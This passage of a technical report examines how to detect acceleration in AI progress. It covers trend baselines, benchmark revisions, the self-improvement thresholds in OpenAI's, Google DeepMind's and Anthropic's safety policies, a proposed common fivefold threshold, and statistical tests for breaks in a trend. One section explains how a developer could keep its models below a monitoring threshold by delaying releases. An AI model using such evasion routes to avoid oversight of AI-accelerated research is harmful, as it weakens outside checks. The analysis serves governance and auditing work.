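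Dividing this by *r*₀ gives the number of years ahead of the old trend. Three years after the single doubling, when the trailing ratio has returned to 1, the models are three years ahead. With 30% annual growth, they are 95 points above the old trend at the end of year 7, or more than eight years ahead.

A one-off jump also opens a gap between a developer and its old trend, but the gap stays the same size. In the earlier example, developer B remains one year ahead of its old trend after its jump, while developer C, which accelerated, gains another year every year. An analyst should therefore check whether the gap keeps growing. A steadily growing gap can also come from an error in the baseline, because the error accumulates. If the baseline rate is 10% too low, a developer will appear more than half a year ahead of trend after five years, even if its rate of progress has not changed.

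### When to reset

Analysts will eventually want a newer baseline, and they should write down the conditions for adopting one in advance. Otherwise they will be tempted to reset the baseline when an alarm becomes inconvenient. The passage of time alone should not justify a reset, because a baseline that moves forward every year is a trailing baseline that is updated less often.

A sensible rule would allow a new baseline only after analysts have established that the rate changed, published an estimate of when and by how much, and collected enough data from the new period, perhaps at least eighteen months and six frontier models. These thresholds are a judgement, but one unusual release could badly distort a baseline that rests on two or three models. The new baseline should begin after the estimated date of the change so that it doesn't mix the two rates.

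Every later report should show the old baseline next to the new one. A reset should not cancel duties that the old baseline had already triggered, such as a promise to strengthen security. Somebody should decide separately and openly whether those duties are still worthwhile. A company whose duties depend on the ratio has an interest in a fast baseline, so someone outside the company should approve the reset.

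Analysts can correct a baseline without moving its dates. Anterola and colleagues note that better scaffolds or more computing power might raise the scores of old models as well as new ones, in which case analysts would have to reassess the baseline trend. Analysts should then recompute the rate for the same period with the new scores and publish both the old and new rates, so that readers can see how much of any change in the ratio came from the correction.

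### When the past itself changes

Even a baseline with fixed dates can move, because each refit of the ECI may slightly shift the scores of old models, as Epoch AI warns. The mix of benchmarks also changes, and their number has grown from 41 in an earlier version of Epoch AI's overview to 59 now. Some of the changes correct mistakes. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of around 40%, so Epoch AI rescales those scores and uses second-version scores instead for any model tested on both.

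The way the index fixes its scale makes these shifts harder to see. Epoch AI holds Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose these are the middle two of four models released a year apart, and the gaps between successive models are 10, 20 and 20 points. New benchmark results then suggest that the middle gap was really 25, while the evidence on the other two is unchanged. The middle gap still has to count as 20, so the others shrink to 8 and 16. Progress in the latest year, which had matched the year before, now looks 20% slower, although nobody has retested the newest model.

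Time horizons have a similar problem, and the newest models are usually the most affected. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the software that fits a success curve to each model's results. The software penalised steep curves, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so progress looked faster than it was. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. If two models released a year apart seem to differ by three doublings, the doubling time appears to be four months. Lowering only the later model's horizon by 20% reduces the difference to about 2.7 doublings and raises the doubling time to about 4.5 months.

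Several other defensible choices would also change the slope of the trend line. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, most horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Capping all task lengths at eight hours reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15% and older ones by less. Because the tasks are nearly saturated, such choices affect the top models most, and those models largely determine the estimate of the current rate.

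Revisions like these can influence decisions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They did so partly because newly tested models had continued the fast trend, and partly because the trend was faster in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 than in version 1.0. The new estimates were one reason Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

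The switch to version 1.1 changed the measure, so only the continued trend was news about AI. Analysts who have both versions can separate the two effects by calculating the slope first for the old models with the old version, then for the same models with the new version, and finally with the new models added. The difference between the first two slopes comes from the revision, and the difference between the last two comes from the new models. METR makes this easier than most by showing versions 1.0 and 1.1 on the same page, with raw data, code and a dated list of updates.

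### Lessons from economic data

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because governments keep revising figures such as national output long after first publishing them. In 2001 Dean Croushore and Tom Stark described a "real-time data set" for the United States, which stores snapshots, called vintages, of the figures as they stood at successive dates from 1965 onwards. With vintages, a researcher can test a forecasting method on the figures available in, say, 1975, rather than on later revisions.

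In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden found that later revisions to the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its estimated trend, were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, before later data are available, rather than from corrections to the published data. Analysts of AI progress are always working at the end of a series, so perfect records would solve only part of their problem.

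### Walk-forward testing

Analysts can use old versions of the scores to find out how a method would have performed. In a walk-forward test, the analyst picks a past date and uses only the scores available by then, in the version that existed at the time. They compute the baseline and the current rate, apply the alarm rule and record the result. Then they move forward a month and repeat until they reach the present. The results show when the rule would have raised an alarm, how late it would have been and how often it would have been wrong. If the analyst adjusts the threshold to improve these results, they need to test the adjusted rule on a later, unused period, or the test will overstate how well the rule works.

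A test can easily include information that was not available at the time. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR published the model's time horizon only on 3 February 2026, according to its list of updates. A test that uses the score from the release date gives the imaginary analyst information more than two months early, which is a large advantage for a method meant to detect an acceleration within a few months.

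*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a simpler test of this kind. It extends the trend in frontier models as of September 2024 and finds that the forecast would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. That cutoff excludes later models from the forecast, but a full walk-forward test would also have to exclude later benchmarks, and 17 of the benchmarks the paper lists came out after the start of September 2024.

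Nobody can run a full test of the ECI that far back. Its current scale depends on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so no 2024 version exists. Epoch AI has published the code, so an analyst could approximate the index for each earlier month from the benchmark results available by then. This rebuilt index would still contain some hindsight, because its designers chose the formula after seeing how progress in 2024 and 2025 turned out.

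## The thresholds AI companies have written

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a safety policy that calls for extra precautions if AI progress reaches a threshold speed. To set such a threshold, a company must choose a baseline and a multiple of it, and decide how long the faster pace must last and whether its cause matters. The three companies made different choices, and Anthropic has changed its baseline twice since February 2026.

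### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then has to strengthen its security. The High threshold concerns productivity, so a model could reach it without changing the pace of progress.

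At the Critical threshold, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified strong enough safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It also reaches the threshold if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the speed-up has to happen before anyone can measure it. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

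The baseline year and the multiple are clear, but OpenAI does not define a generation or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that this makes the threshold hardly falsifiable. It also argues that the halt would come too late. If "several months" means six, the post estimates that about three years' worth of progress would happen first. Six months at five times the old pace accounts for two and a half years' worth, and any gradual build-up would add to that. The post also notes that when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. It adds that OpenAI may, under certain conditions, relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them.

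The post's alternative is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body deciding whether it has. This threshold is on the level of capability, so it needs no baseline. But two months of work is more than 300 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026.

OpenAI kept using its framework in 2026. That year, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

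### Google DeepMind's threshold without a number

The threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to a model that people have used to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) use the same wording. The acceleration has to result from the use of AI, but the framework gives no multiple or duration for it and no date for the historical rates. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a 30% rise is substantial or whether progress would have to double.

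Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". This lets the company act on evidence that no formula anticipated, but it also means outsiders could rarely prove the company wrong if it decided an acceleration was not substantial.

For a model at this threshold, Google DeepMind recommends the third of five security levels for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. It does not recommend a higher level, partly because it expects acceleration to come from models built into research workflows, and copying the weights would not give a thief those workflows. It recommends the fourth level for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones, in case a model would cross a real threshold between two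 assessments.

### How Anthropic's baseline changed

According to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

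The difference matters because doubling research work does not necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, because a second ninefold gain multiplies the first.

By version 3.2, from 29 April, the threshold no longer used a dated baseline. Instead, the pace had to be double what Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". Anthropic probably made this change in version 3.1, because its summary of version 3.2 lists only changes to governance. It described the edits in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but replacing a dated baseline with a counterfactual one is a large change for anyone trying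 to check the threshold from outside.

An outsider can calculate the ratio from scores when the baseline is a specific past period, but when the baseline is counterfactual, a small difference in an estimate can change the verdict. Suppose a company's models gain 24 points in a year. The pace has more than doubled if they would have gained 11 without AI's help, but not if they would have gained 13. The company has most of the evidence about which figure is right.

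Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from 8 July, partly repairs this. The pace must now be double both the expected rate without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without them. "Extended" means over at least three model generations. If *R* is the current rate, *c* the counterfactual rate and *f* the fastest observed rate, the condition is

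*R* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *f*)

An outsider who knows *R* and *f* can therefore sometimes rule out an observed doubling, but can never confirm one. If *f* is 14 points a year and *R* is 24, the ratio is 1.7 and the condition fails whatever *c* is. The same company would have met the threshold under version 3.2 if *c* was 11, because the second baseline makes the threshold harder to reach only when research without AI would have slowed down. If *R* is 30, it is more than double *f*, but the condition still fails if extra staff and computing power alone would have raised progress to 18. Outsiders can only partly check even *f*, since Anthropic decides when AI contributions became significant.

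Under both versions, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In version 3.2, it was enough that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in version 3.4 this must seem likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports gains above the company's previous trend but attributes them to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and so concludes that the model did not cross the threshold.

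| Policy | Baseline | Multiple | Duration | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2024 | 5 | "Several months" | Yes, the model must cause the speed-up |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | "Historical rates", undated | None | None | Yes, it must result from using AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | 2018 to 2024 | 2 | One year | Yes, AI must cause it |
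| Anthropic, version 3.2, April 2026 | Expected rate without significant AI contributions | 2 | One year's progress, observed or expected | Yes, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | The higher of that expected rate and the fastest extended rate observed without significant AI contributions | 2 | One year's progress, observed or expected | Yes, as in version 3.2 |

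Models would also reach Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In either case, Anthropic's planned response is milder than OpenAI's halt. It includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development activity, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

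### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic's threshold applies when the company can "observe or expect" a doubling. The word "expect" became important in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

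The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. This doesn't contradict the later statement, which was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

A company that acts on expectations can take precautions earlier, because a benchmark trend only shows the results of research already done. But outsiders then have even less to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

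The observed evidence was not clear either. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 using figures from the report's private version. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so knowing whether the threshold was crossed reveals little about the size of the acceleration.

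METR had also seen non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. Even so, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all three companies could accept and outsiders could check. A company crosses it if its models improve at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They recommend the ECI as the measure, and define a company's rate of improvement from its previous record-setting model to its latest one as

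*r*ₙ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁)/(*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁)

where *C*ₙ is the score of the company's *n*th frontier model and *t*ₙ its release date. The company has crossed the threshold if

*r*ₙ/*r*₀ ≥ 5 and *t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁ ≥ 3 months

The baseline rate *r*₀ is the slope of the company's own trend over a fixed period, so that it cannot rise as progress accelerates.

A company that releases models often could never meet the second condition, however fast it improved. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow a comparison with an earlier model, *k* releases back:

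*r*ₙ,ₖ = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ)/(*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ)

Suppose the baseline is one point a month, and a company releases models at months 0, 2 and 4 with scores of 150, 161 and 171. Each release comes only two months after the last, so the basic rule never applies. But the third model scores 21 points more than the first, a gain over four months that is 5.25 times the baseline rate, so the company crosses the threshold. If progress is steady or speeding up, the company only needs to compare its latest model with the most recent one that is at least three months older, because progress in earlier periods was no faster.

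Applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the rule gave a ratio of about 2.7, well below five.

### Why five times for three months matches twice for a year

The proposal seems much weaker than Anthropic's doubling, but the two can produce the same amount of extra progress. If a company runs at *m* times the baseline rate for *T* years, it gains *m r*₀*T* points instead of *r*₀*T*, so

extra progress = (*m* − 1)*r*₀*T*

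Progressing at twice the baseline rate for one year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of baseline progress. Progressing at five times the baseline rate for three months adds the same amount, (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. The two cases also match if capability grows exponentially, since capability ends up above the old trend by a factor of e^((*m* − 1)*r*₀*T*), which equals e^(*r*₀) in both.

| Pace, as a multiple of baseline | Time to gain one extra baseline year | Baseline years ahead of trend after one year |
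|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 months | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 1 |
| 3 | 6 months | 2 |
| 4 | 4 months | 3 |
| 5 | 3 months | 4 |

A company that runs at five times the baseline for three months and at the ordinary rate for the next nine makes 15 + 9 = 24 months of baseline progress in a year, so it has also doubled its pace over the year as a whole. But a company can double its pace for a year without ever reaching five times the baseline. This is why Anterola and colleagues treat the fivefold threshold as the common minimum. They also consider it compatible with Google DeepMind's threshold, because the company doesn't define "substantially".

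The equivalence holds only if "several months" means three and the 2024 rate equals the average for 2018 to 2024. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold allows two extra baseline years. If the 2024 rate was 30% higher than the average, five times that rate for three months would give about 1.4 extra years of progress at the average rate.

The paper's formula is sound, but it no longer describes Anthropic's policy. The derivation uses the old baseline of 2018 to 2024, although the paper quotes version 3.2, which had already replaced that baseline. Version 3.4 had been in force for twelve days when the paper appeared on 20 July. With a counterfactual baseline, the equivalence holds only if progress without AI would have continued at the fixed rate *r*₀.

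### What the common threshold would miss

A company whose pace quadrupled and stayed at that level would never trigger the alarm. Each year it would gain another three baseline years on its old trend, so after three years it would be nine baseline years ahead. Anterola and colleagues intend their threshold as a minimum, and companies can adopt stricter ones. That answers the objection for a careful company, but a common minimum matters most for companies that would do no more than it requires.

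The equivalence suggests a better rule, which would raise an alarm when a company's progress over any period of up to twelve months exceeds what the baseline rate would produce by at least one baseline year. Progress at five times the baseline rate would trigger the alarm after three months, at four times after four months, and at twice after a year. Progress at 1.5 times the baseline rate would still never trigger it.

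The high multiple does make an acceleration easier to distinguish from measurement error over short periods. At 14 ECI points a year, normal progress in three months is 3.5 points, and five times that is 17.5. If each score may be off by about 3.5 points, as the interval for Gemini 3 Pro suggests, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores may be off by about 5. Normal progress could then look like 8.5 points, still less than half of the fivefold threshold. A doubling would add only 3.5 points more than normal in three months, which this much error could easily hide or imitate.

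However, because the rule compares only two models, a one-off jump can look like an acceleration. In the earlier example, developer B normally gained 5 points every six months and once gained 15. If it had gained 25, it would have crossed the threshold, even though it then returned to its old rate. A real acceleration can also go undetected when releases are far apart. If the company that made 24 months of progress in a year had released nothing between the start and end of that year, its ratio would be 2, which would hide its three months at five times the baseline.

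The threshold also lags, because a new model's score reflects research done before the model existed. The model's own contribution can only appear in the scores of its successors. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes the threshold conservative, and so easier for every company to accept. But being conservative about declaring an acceleration also delays precautions.

Unlike the companies' thresholds, the formula does not account for the cause of an acceleration. To help identify the cause, Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for faster gains on AI research tasks or a sudden rise in computing power. They add that faster progress from any cause could justify extra precautions, because other dangers from AI would also arrive sooner.

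A company could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. Suppose the baseline is 14 points a year and a company finishes a model every three months, each 20 points better than the last. That is 80 points a year, or 5.7 times the baseline. If the company holds the next model back for a month, the gap between releases becomes four months and the ratio falls to 4.3.

To repeat the trick, the company has to delay each model longer than the one before. If it delays every later model by one month as well, the gaps return to three months and the ratio to 5.7. To keep the gaps at four months, it has to delay the next model by two months, the one after by three, and the fourth by four. By then its customers would be using a model more than a generation behind its best, and it could lose business. Its researchers could still use each new model at once, so any feedback from AI to AI research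 would continue at full speed.

A delay for safety testing can have the same effect without any intention to deceive. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use internal release dates where companies publish them. They suggest that if a company delayed releases to stay below the threshold, external auditors might have to measure its models' capabilities before release.

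## Testing past data for a change of slope

The common threshold compares two models at a time, but economists have tests that use the whole series. They developed these tests to find out, often years later, whether the growth of output or productivity had changed. Analysts can also apply them to AI scores.

### One line or two

*Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) presents a test of whether additional observations belong to the same fitted line as the earlier ones. The usual form of the test fits the data twice, once with a single line and once with a separate line on each side of a given date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

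Take ten invented frontier scores, three months apart:

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 105 | 109 | 111 | 117 | 118 | 122 | 127 | 134 | 137 |

The company behind these scores truly improves at a constant 4 points per quarter, and each score has an error of up to 2 points. The chart still seems to bend upwards around month 18.

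The best single line rises by 4 points a quarter. Its misses, squared and added up, come to 18. The best pair of lines that meet at month 18 rises by 3.58 points a quarter before that month and 5.09 after it, a slope ratio of 1.42, and its squared misses add up to only 8.97. The test statistic is

F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂)/*k*] / [SSR₂/(*n* − *p*)]

where SSR₁ and SSR₂ are the two sums, *k* is the number of extra coefficients (here one, the second slope), *n* is the number of scores and *p* is the number of coefficients in the larger model (here three). So F = 9.03/(8.97/7) = 7.04.

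If progress is steady and the errors are independent and normally distributed, F exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in a long series. In a series of ten, the 5% threshold is 5.59, and F reaches 7.04 or more about 3% of the time, in which case an analyst applying the standard test would report a significant acceleration that never happened.

Chow's version lets the two lines start at different levels, whereas the lines in this example have to meet. Joined lines need one fewer coefficient, but a one-off jump can then look like a change of slope. If a jump is plausible, as it was when reasoning models appeared, the analyst should allow for both a jump and a change of slope, even though the extra coefficient means the evidence must be stronger.

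### The price of choosing the date

The 3% is correct only if the analyst chose month 18 without looking at the scores, for example because the company had announced a new training method that month. An analyst who chose it because the chart bends there has in effect tried every date and kept the best one.

| Month of the break | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 4.44 | 7.04 | 4.72 |

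Only month 18 has an F above 5.59. With six dates to choose from, steady progress produces a largest F of 7.04 or more about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for a single date chosen in advance.

In 1960 the economist Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic for every possible date and taking the largest. Nobody could use this properly until 1993, when Donald Andrews worked out how large the maximum tends to be when nothing has changed. Andrews (2003) published a corrected table of critical values in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. For one coefficient, and a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, the 5% critical value is 8.68 instead of 3.84. The example's 7.04 is just below even the 10% value, 7.12. The 5% value rises to 9.71 if the search leaves out only 5% at each end, or to 11.72 if two coefficients can change.

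These figures are only a rough guide for AI scores. They are meant for long series with explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout, and a time trend does not. A bootstrap works better for a short series. The analyst fits a single line to the data and uses it to generate thousands of artificial series with realistic errors and no break. The analyst then finds the break date that gives the largest F in each artificial series, and counts how often that F is at least as high as the largest F from the real data.

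Andrews's table and a bootstrap can give very different p-values for the same test. In his lecture *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests a model of US output with about fifty years of quarterly data. The table gives a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break, but a bootstrap gives 0.106.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 AI models design machine-learning experiments, and searched for a break with at least three models on each side. It took two measures from the same runs. The first is how much less computing time a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score. The trend in this measure broke in December 2025, when its doubling time fell from 14 months to 3. The second is the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time. Its largest F was 7.2, well above 3.84, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, so Jaffe and Sherburn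 report no acceleration on it.

### More than one break

AI progress may have changed pace several times. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the search to any number of breaks. The method finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared errors, then tests whether each additional break significantly improves the fit.

Trying every combination of dates would take too long in a large dataset, but many combinations share stretches of data. A series of *n* points contains at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 stretches, or 55 for ten scores. A computer fits a line to each stretch once and then finds the combination of stretches that fits best.

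Testing for several breaks can also reveal a change that a single-break test misses. Suppose progress speeds up for a year and then returns to its old rate. The first and last slopes are the same, so a single break explains little. In *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, Casini and Perron (2018) therefore recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum, because a test that starts from zero and adds breaks one at a time sometimes stops too early. They also cite a finding that estimating the dates one by one, which works for many kinds of data, fails for breaks in a linear trend, so an analyst of AI trends should estimate all the dates together.

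The method needs far more data than we have on AI progress. With two breaks in ten scores, each of the three slopes would be estimated from three or four scores, and almost any series that short contains a stretch that looks unusually steep.

### Choosing between shapes

A break is only one way for a trend to bend. Progress could also accelerate smoothly, and more flexible curves will always fit past scores better, so analysts need a way to penalise flexibility. An information criterion does this with a formula. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

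BIC = *n* ln(SSR/*n*) + *p* ln *n*

and the model with the lowest value wins. Here *p* should include the break date, because the analyst estimated that too. The single line then scores 10.5 and the two joined lines 8.1, so the BIC prefers a break that does not exist. Another criterion, the Akaike information criterion with a correction for small samples, penalises extra coefficients much more heavily when data are few. It gives 15.9 for the line and 23.9 for the break, so it prefers the line. With ten scores, the verdict can depend on which criterion the analyst happens to use. Casini and Perron report simulations in which tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

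The next table adds two smooth curves, a quadratic and a hyperbola. The hyperbola has the form score = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), so it rises to infinity at the date *t*₀.

| Curve | Squared misses | Forecast one year after the last score | Forecast two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 18.0 | 152 | 168 |
| Two joined lines | 9.0 | 158 | 178 |
| Quadratic | 13.3 | 158 | 182 |
| Hyperbola | 12.8 | 160 | 190 |

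The joined lines describe a sudden change and the quadratic a gradual one, yet a year later their forecasts still agree to within a tenth of a point. The hyperbola fits slightly better than the quadratic and reaches infinity about eight and a half years after the last score. That forecast follows from the hyperbola's formula and is not justified by anything in the ten scores.

S-curves cause the opposite problem, because their slowdown is hard to detect early. A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. When it reaches 10% of the ceiling, it is only 10% below the original exponential. Estimates of recent models' time horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more in each direction, so a 10% gap would be undetectable. The sum of two overlapping S-curves can also look like a break, because growth speeds up when the second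 curve takes off.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits two curves of this kind to METR's time horizons, one for base models and one for reasoning. It puts the midpoint of the first just after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and projects that the second will soon pass its midpoint and capabilities will level off. But because so few models are available, the paper tests the curves on the same data it fitted them to, so a good fit is weak evidence about a ceiling that no model has yet come near. METR's chart ran until Claude Mythos in May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) still describes the growth in time horizons as exponential.

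Nguyen and Fithian's own analysis suggests another possible source of bends. They estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company whose models improved steadily would appear to speed up when they reached the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when they passed it. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart could also hide a real acceleration after 30 minutes.

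Predicting unseen data is a better test of a curve than fitting known data. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve this way, including a line, a line with a single break, a quadratic and a hyperbola. As in a walk-forward test, it refitted the curves after adding each score and forecast the remaining scores. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also checked whether removing any single score, or any tenth of the data in its daily versions, would change which curve did best. On each measure that had accelerated, several accelerating curves remained plausible, so Epoch AI could reject steady progress but could not determine the exact shape of the acceleration.

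This kind of test shows that the break in the invented scores is false. With only the first eight scores, F is below 1 at every date, and the best-fitting break is a slowdown. A straight line through those eight forecasts 130 and 134 for the last two, which were actually 134 and 137. All the evidence for an acceleration comes from those last two scores, so the acceleration could not have been estimated from earlier scores and then tested on later ones.

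Including a real change of slope in a forecast can make the forecast worse. Soon after the change, there are few data points from which to estimate the new slope, so the estimate may be badly wrong. Boot and Pick (2017) show that if the change was small, a forecaster does better to ignore it, because the error from estimating a new slope is larger than the error from keeping the old one. The rate may therefore have changed even if allowing for a change does not improve the forecast.

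### Why frontier scores need extra care

Standard tests assume that each score has its own independent error. Frontier scores violate this assumption because the analyst keeps only record-setting scores. Suppose ten equally capable models are released in turn, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the record would end up about 3 points above the models' true level. A lucky score also remains the record until another model beats it, and that model is more likely than usual to have been lucky too.

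Turning records into daily data makes the problem worse if the analyst then uses an ordinary F-test. If five models set records in a year, carrying each record forward until the next gives 365 values, and the test treats them all as independent observations although there are only five scores. Epoch AI used both daily and per-release data and reached similar conclusions. For the daily data, it removed whole blocks of days rather than single days because each day's value is nearly the same as its neighbours'.

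Errors can also accumulate. Each model builds on the last, so a company that has a lucky quarter may start the next one from a higher level. Progress then follows a random walk around its trend, and random walks often drift in ways that look like a change of slope. In that case the analyst should test the gains between scores instead of the scores. The invented company gained an average of 3.67 points a quarter up to month 18 and 5 points a quarter after it. Testing for a change in the average gain at that date gives an F of 0.98 instead of 7.04.

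Casini and Perron describe tests designed to work whether or not errors accumulate, including one that combines evidence from levels and gains. An analyst with only ten scores should at least report the results of testing both levels and gains, because so few scores give little indication of which test is appropriate.

The newest score has especially high leverage, or influence on the fitted line, because no later scores constrain the line. In the example with joined lines, raising the last score by 1 point raises the fitted line at that date by about 0.67 points. F at month 18 would have been 16.3 if the last model had scored 139 instead of 137, and 1.8 if it had scored 135, in which case no other date would have given a higher F. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro extends more than 4 points above its estimate, so errors of 2 points are ordinary. Analysts should repeat every test without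 the newest model and publish both results.

### Breaks near the end of the series

These tests are weakest at detecting recent changes, which are the ones people most want to know about. Hansen recommends the usual rule of searching for a break only in the middle 70% of the data. In a series of evenly spaced scores from January 2023 to December 2026, this excludes roughly the last seven months from the search.

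Searching for a break closer to the end of the data increases false alarms. In *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, van Norden (2010) simulated 55 years of monthly data with no break. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 5.9% of the time when the search skipped the first and last 15% of the data, and 8.6% when it skipped only 5% at each end. With ten years of data, the distortion was many times greater.

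Andrews also designed a test for the end of a series. It compares how badly the trend fits the last few observations with how badly it fits every earlier stretch of the same length. If few earlier stretches fit as poorly, something has probably changed. But ten frontier scores provide only seven earlier stretches to compare with the last two scores, so the p-value can move only in steps of about 14 percentage points, which is too coarse for a 5% test. Noisier scores can also trigger the test when the trend hasn't changed.

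Confirming an acceleration takes time even with much better data. Van Norden applied this test to simulated series based on Canadian productivity, which grew by 1.4% a year. The test had an even chance of detecting a doubling of the growth rate after about six quarters, and a 50% increase in the rate after about five years. These results assume the analyst already knows the date of the break, which makes detection easier. AI grows much faster than productivity relative to measurement error, so the delays may differ, but a smaller change will take much longer to confirm in either field.

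US productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, yet van Norden quotes economists who found no real evidence of a change in the trend even in 1998. Professional opinion shifted only around 2000. Canada provides an example of the opposite mistake, where strong evidence of a slowdown appeared in the data of early 2001 but had disappeared by the start of 2002. Some reversals of this kind came from revisions to old figures, and others came from new observations.

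It takes even longer to establish when a break happened than whether one happened. Hansen estimates that any break in his model of US output came at the end of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, but another gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes his estimate. An analyst who wants to link an AI acceleration to a particular model or training method should report the best-fitting date along with the range of dates that fit nearly as well.

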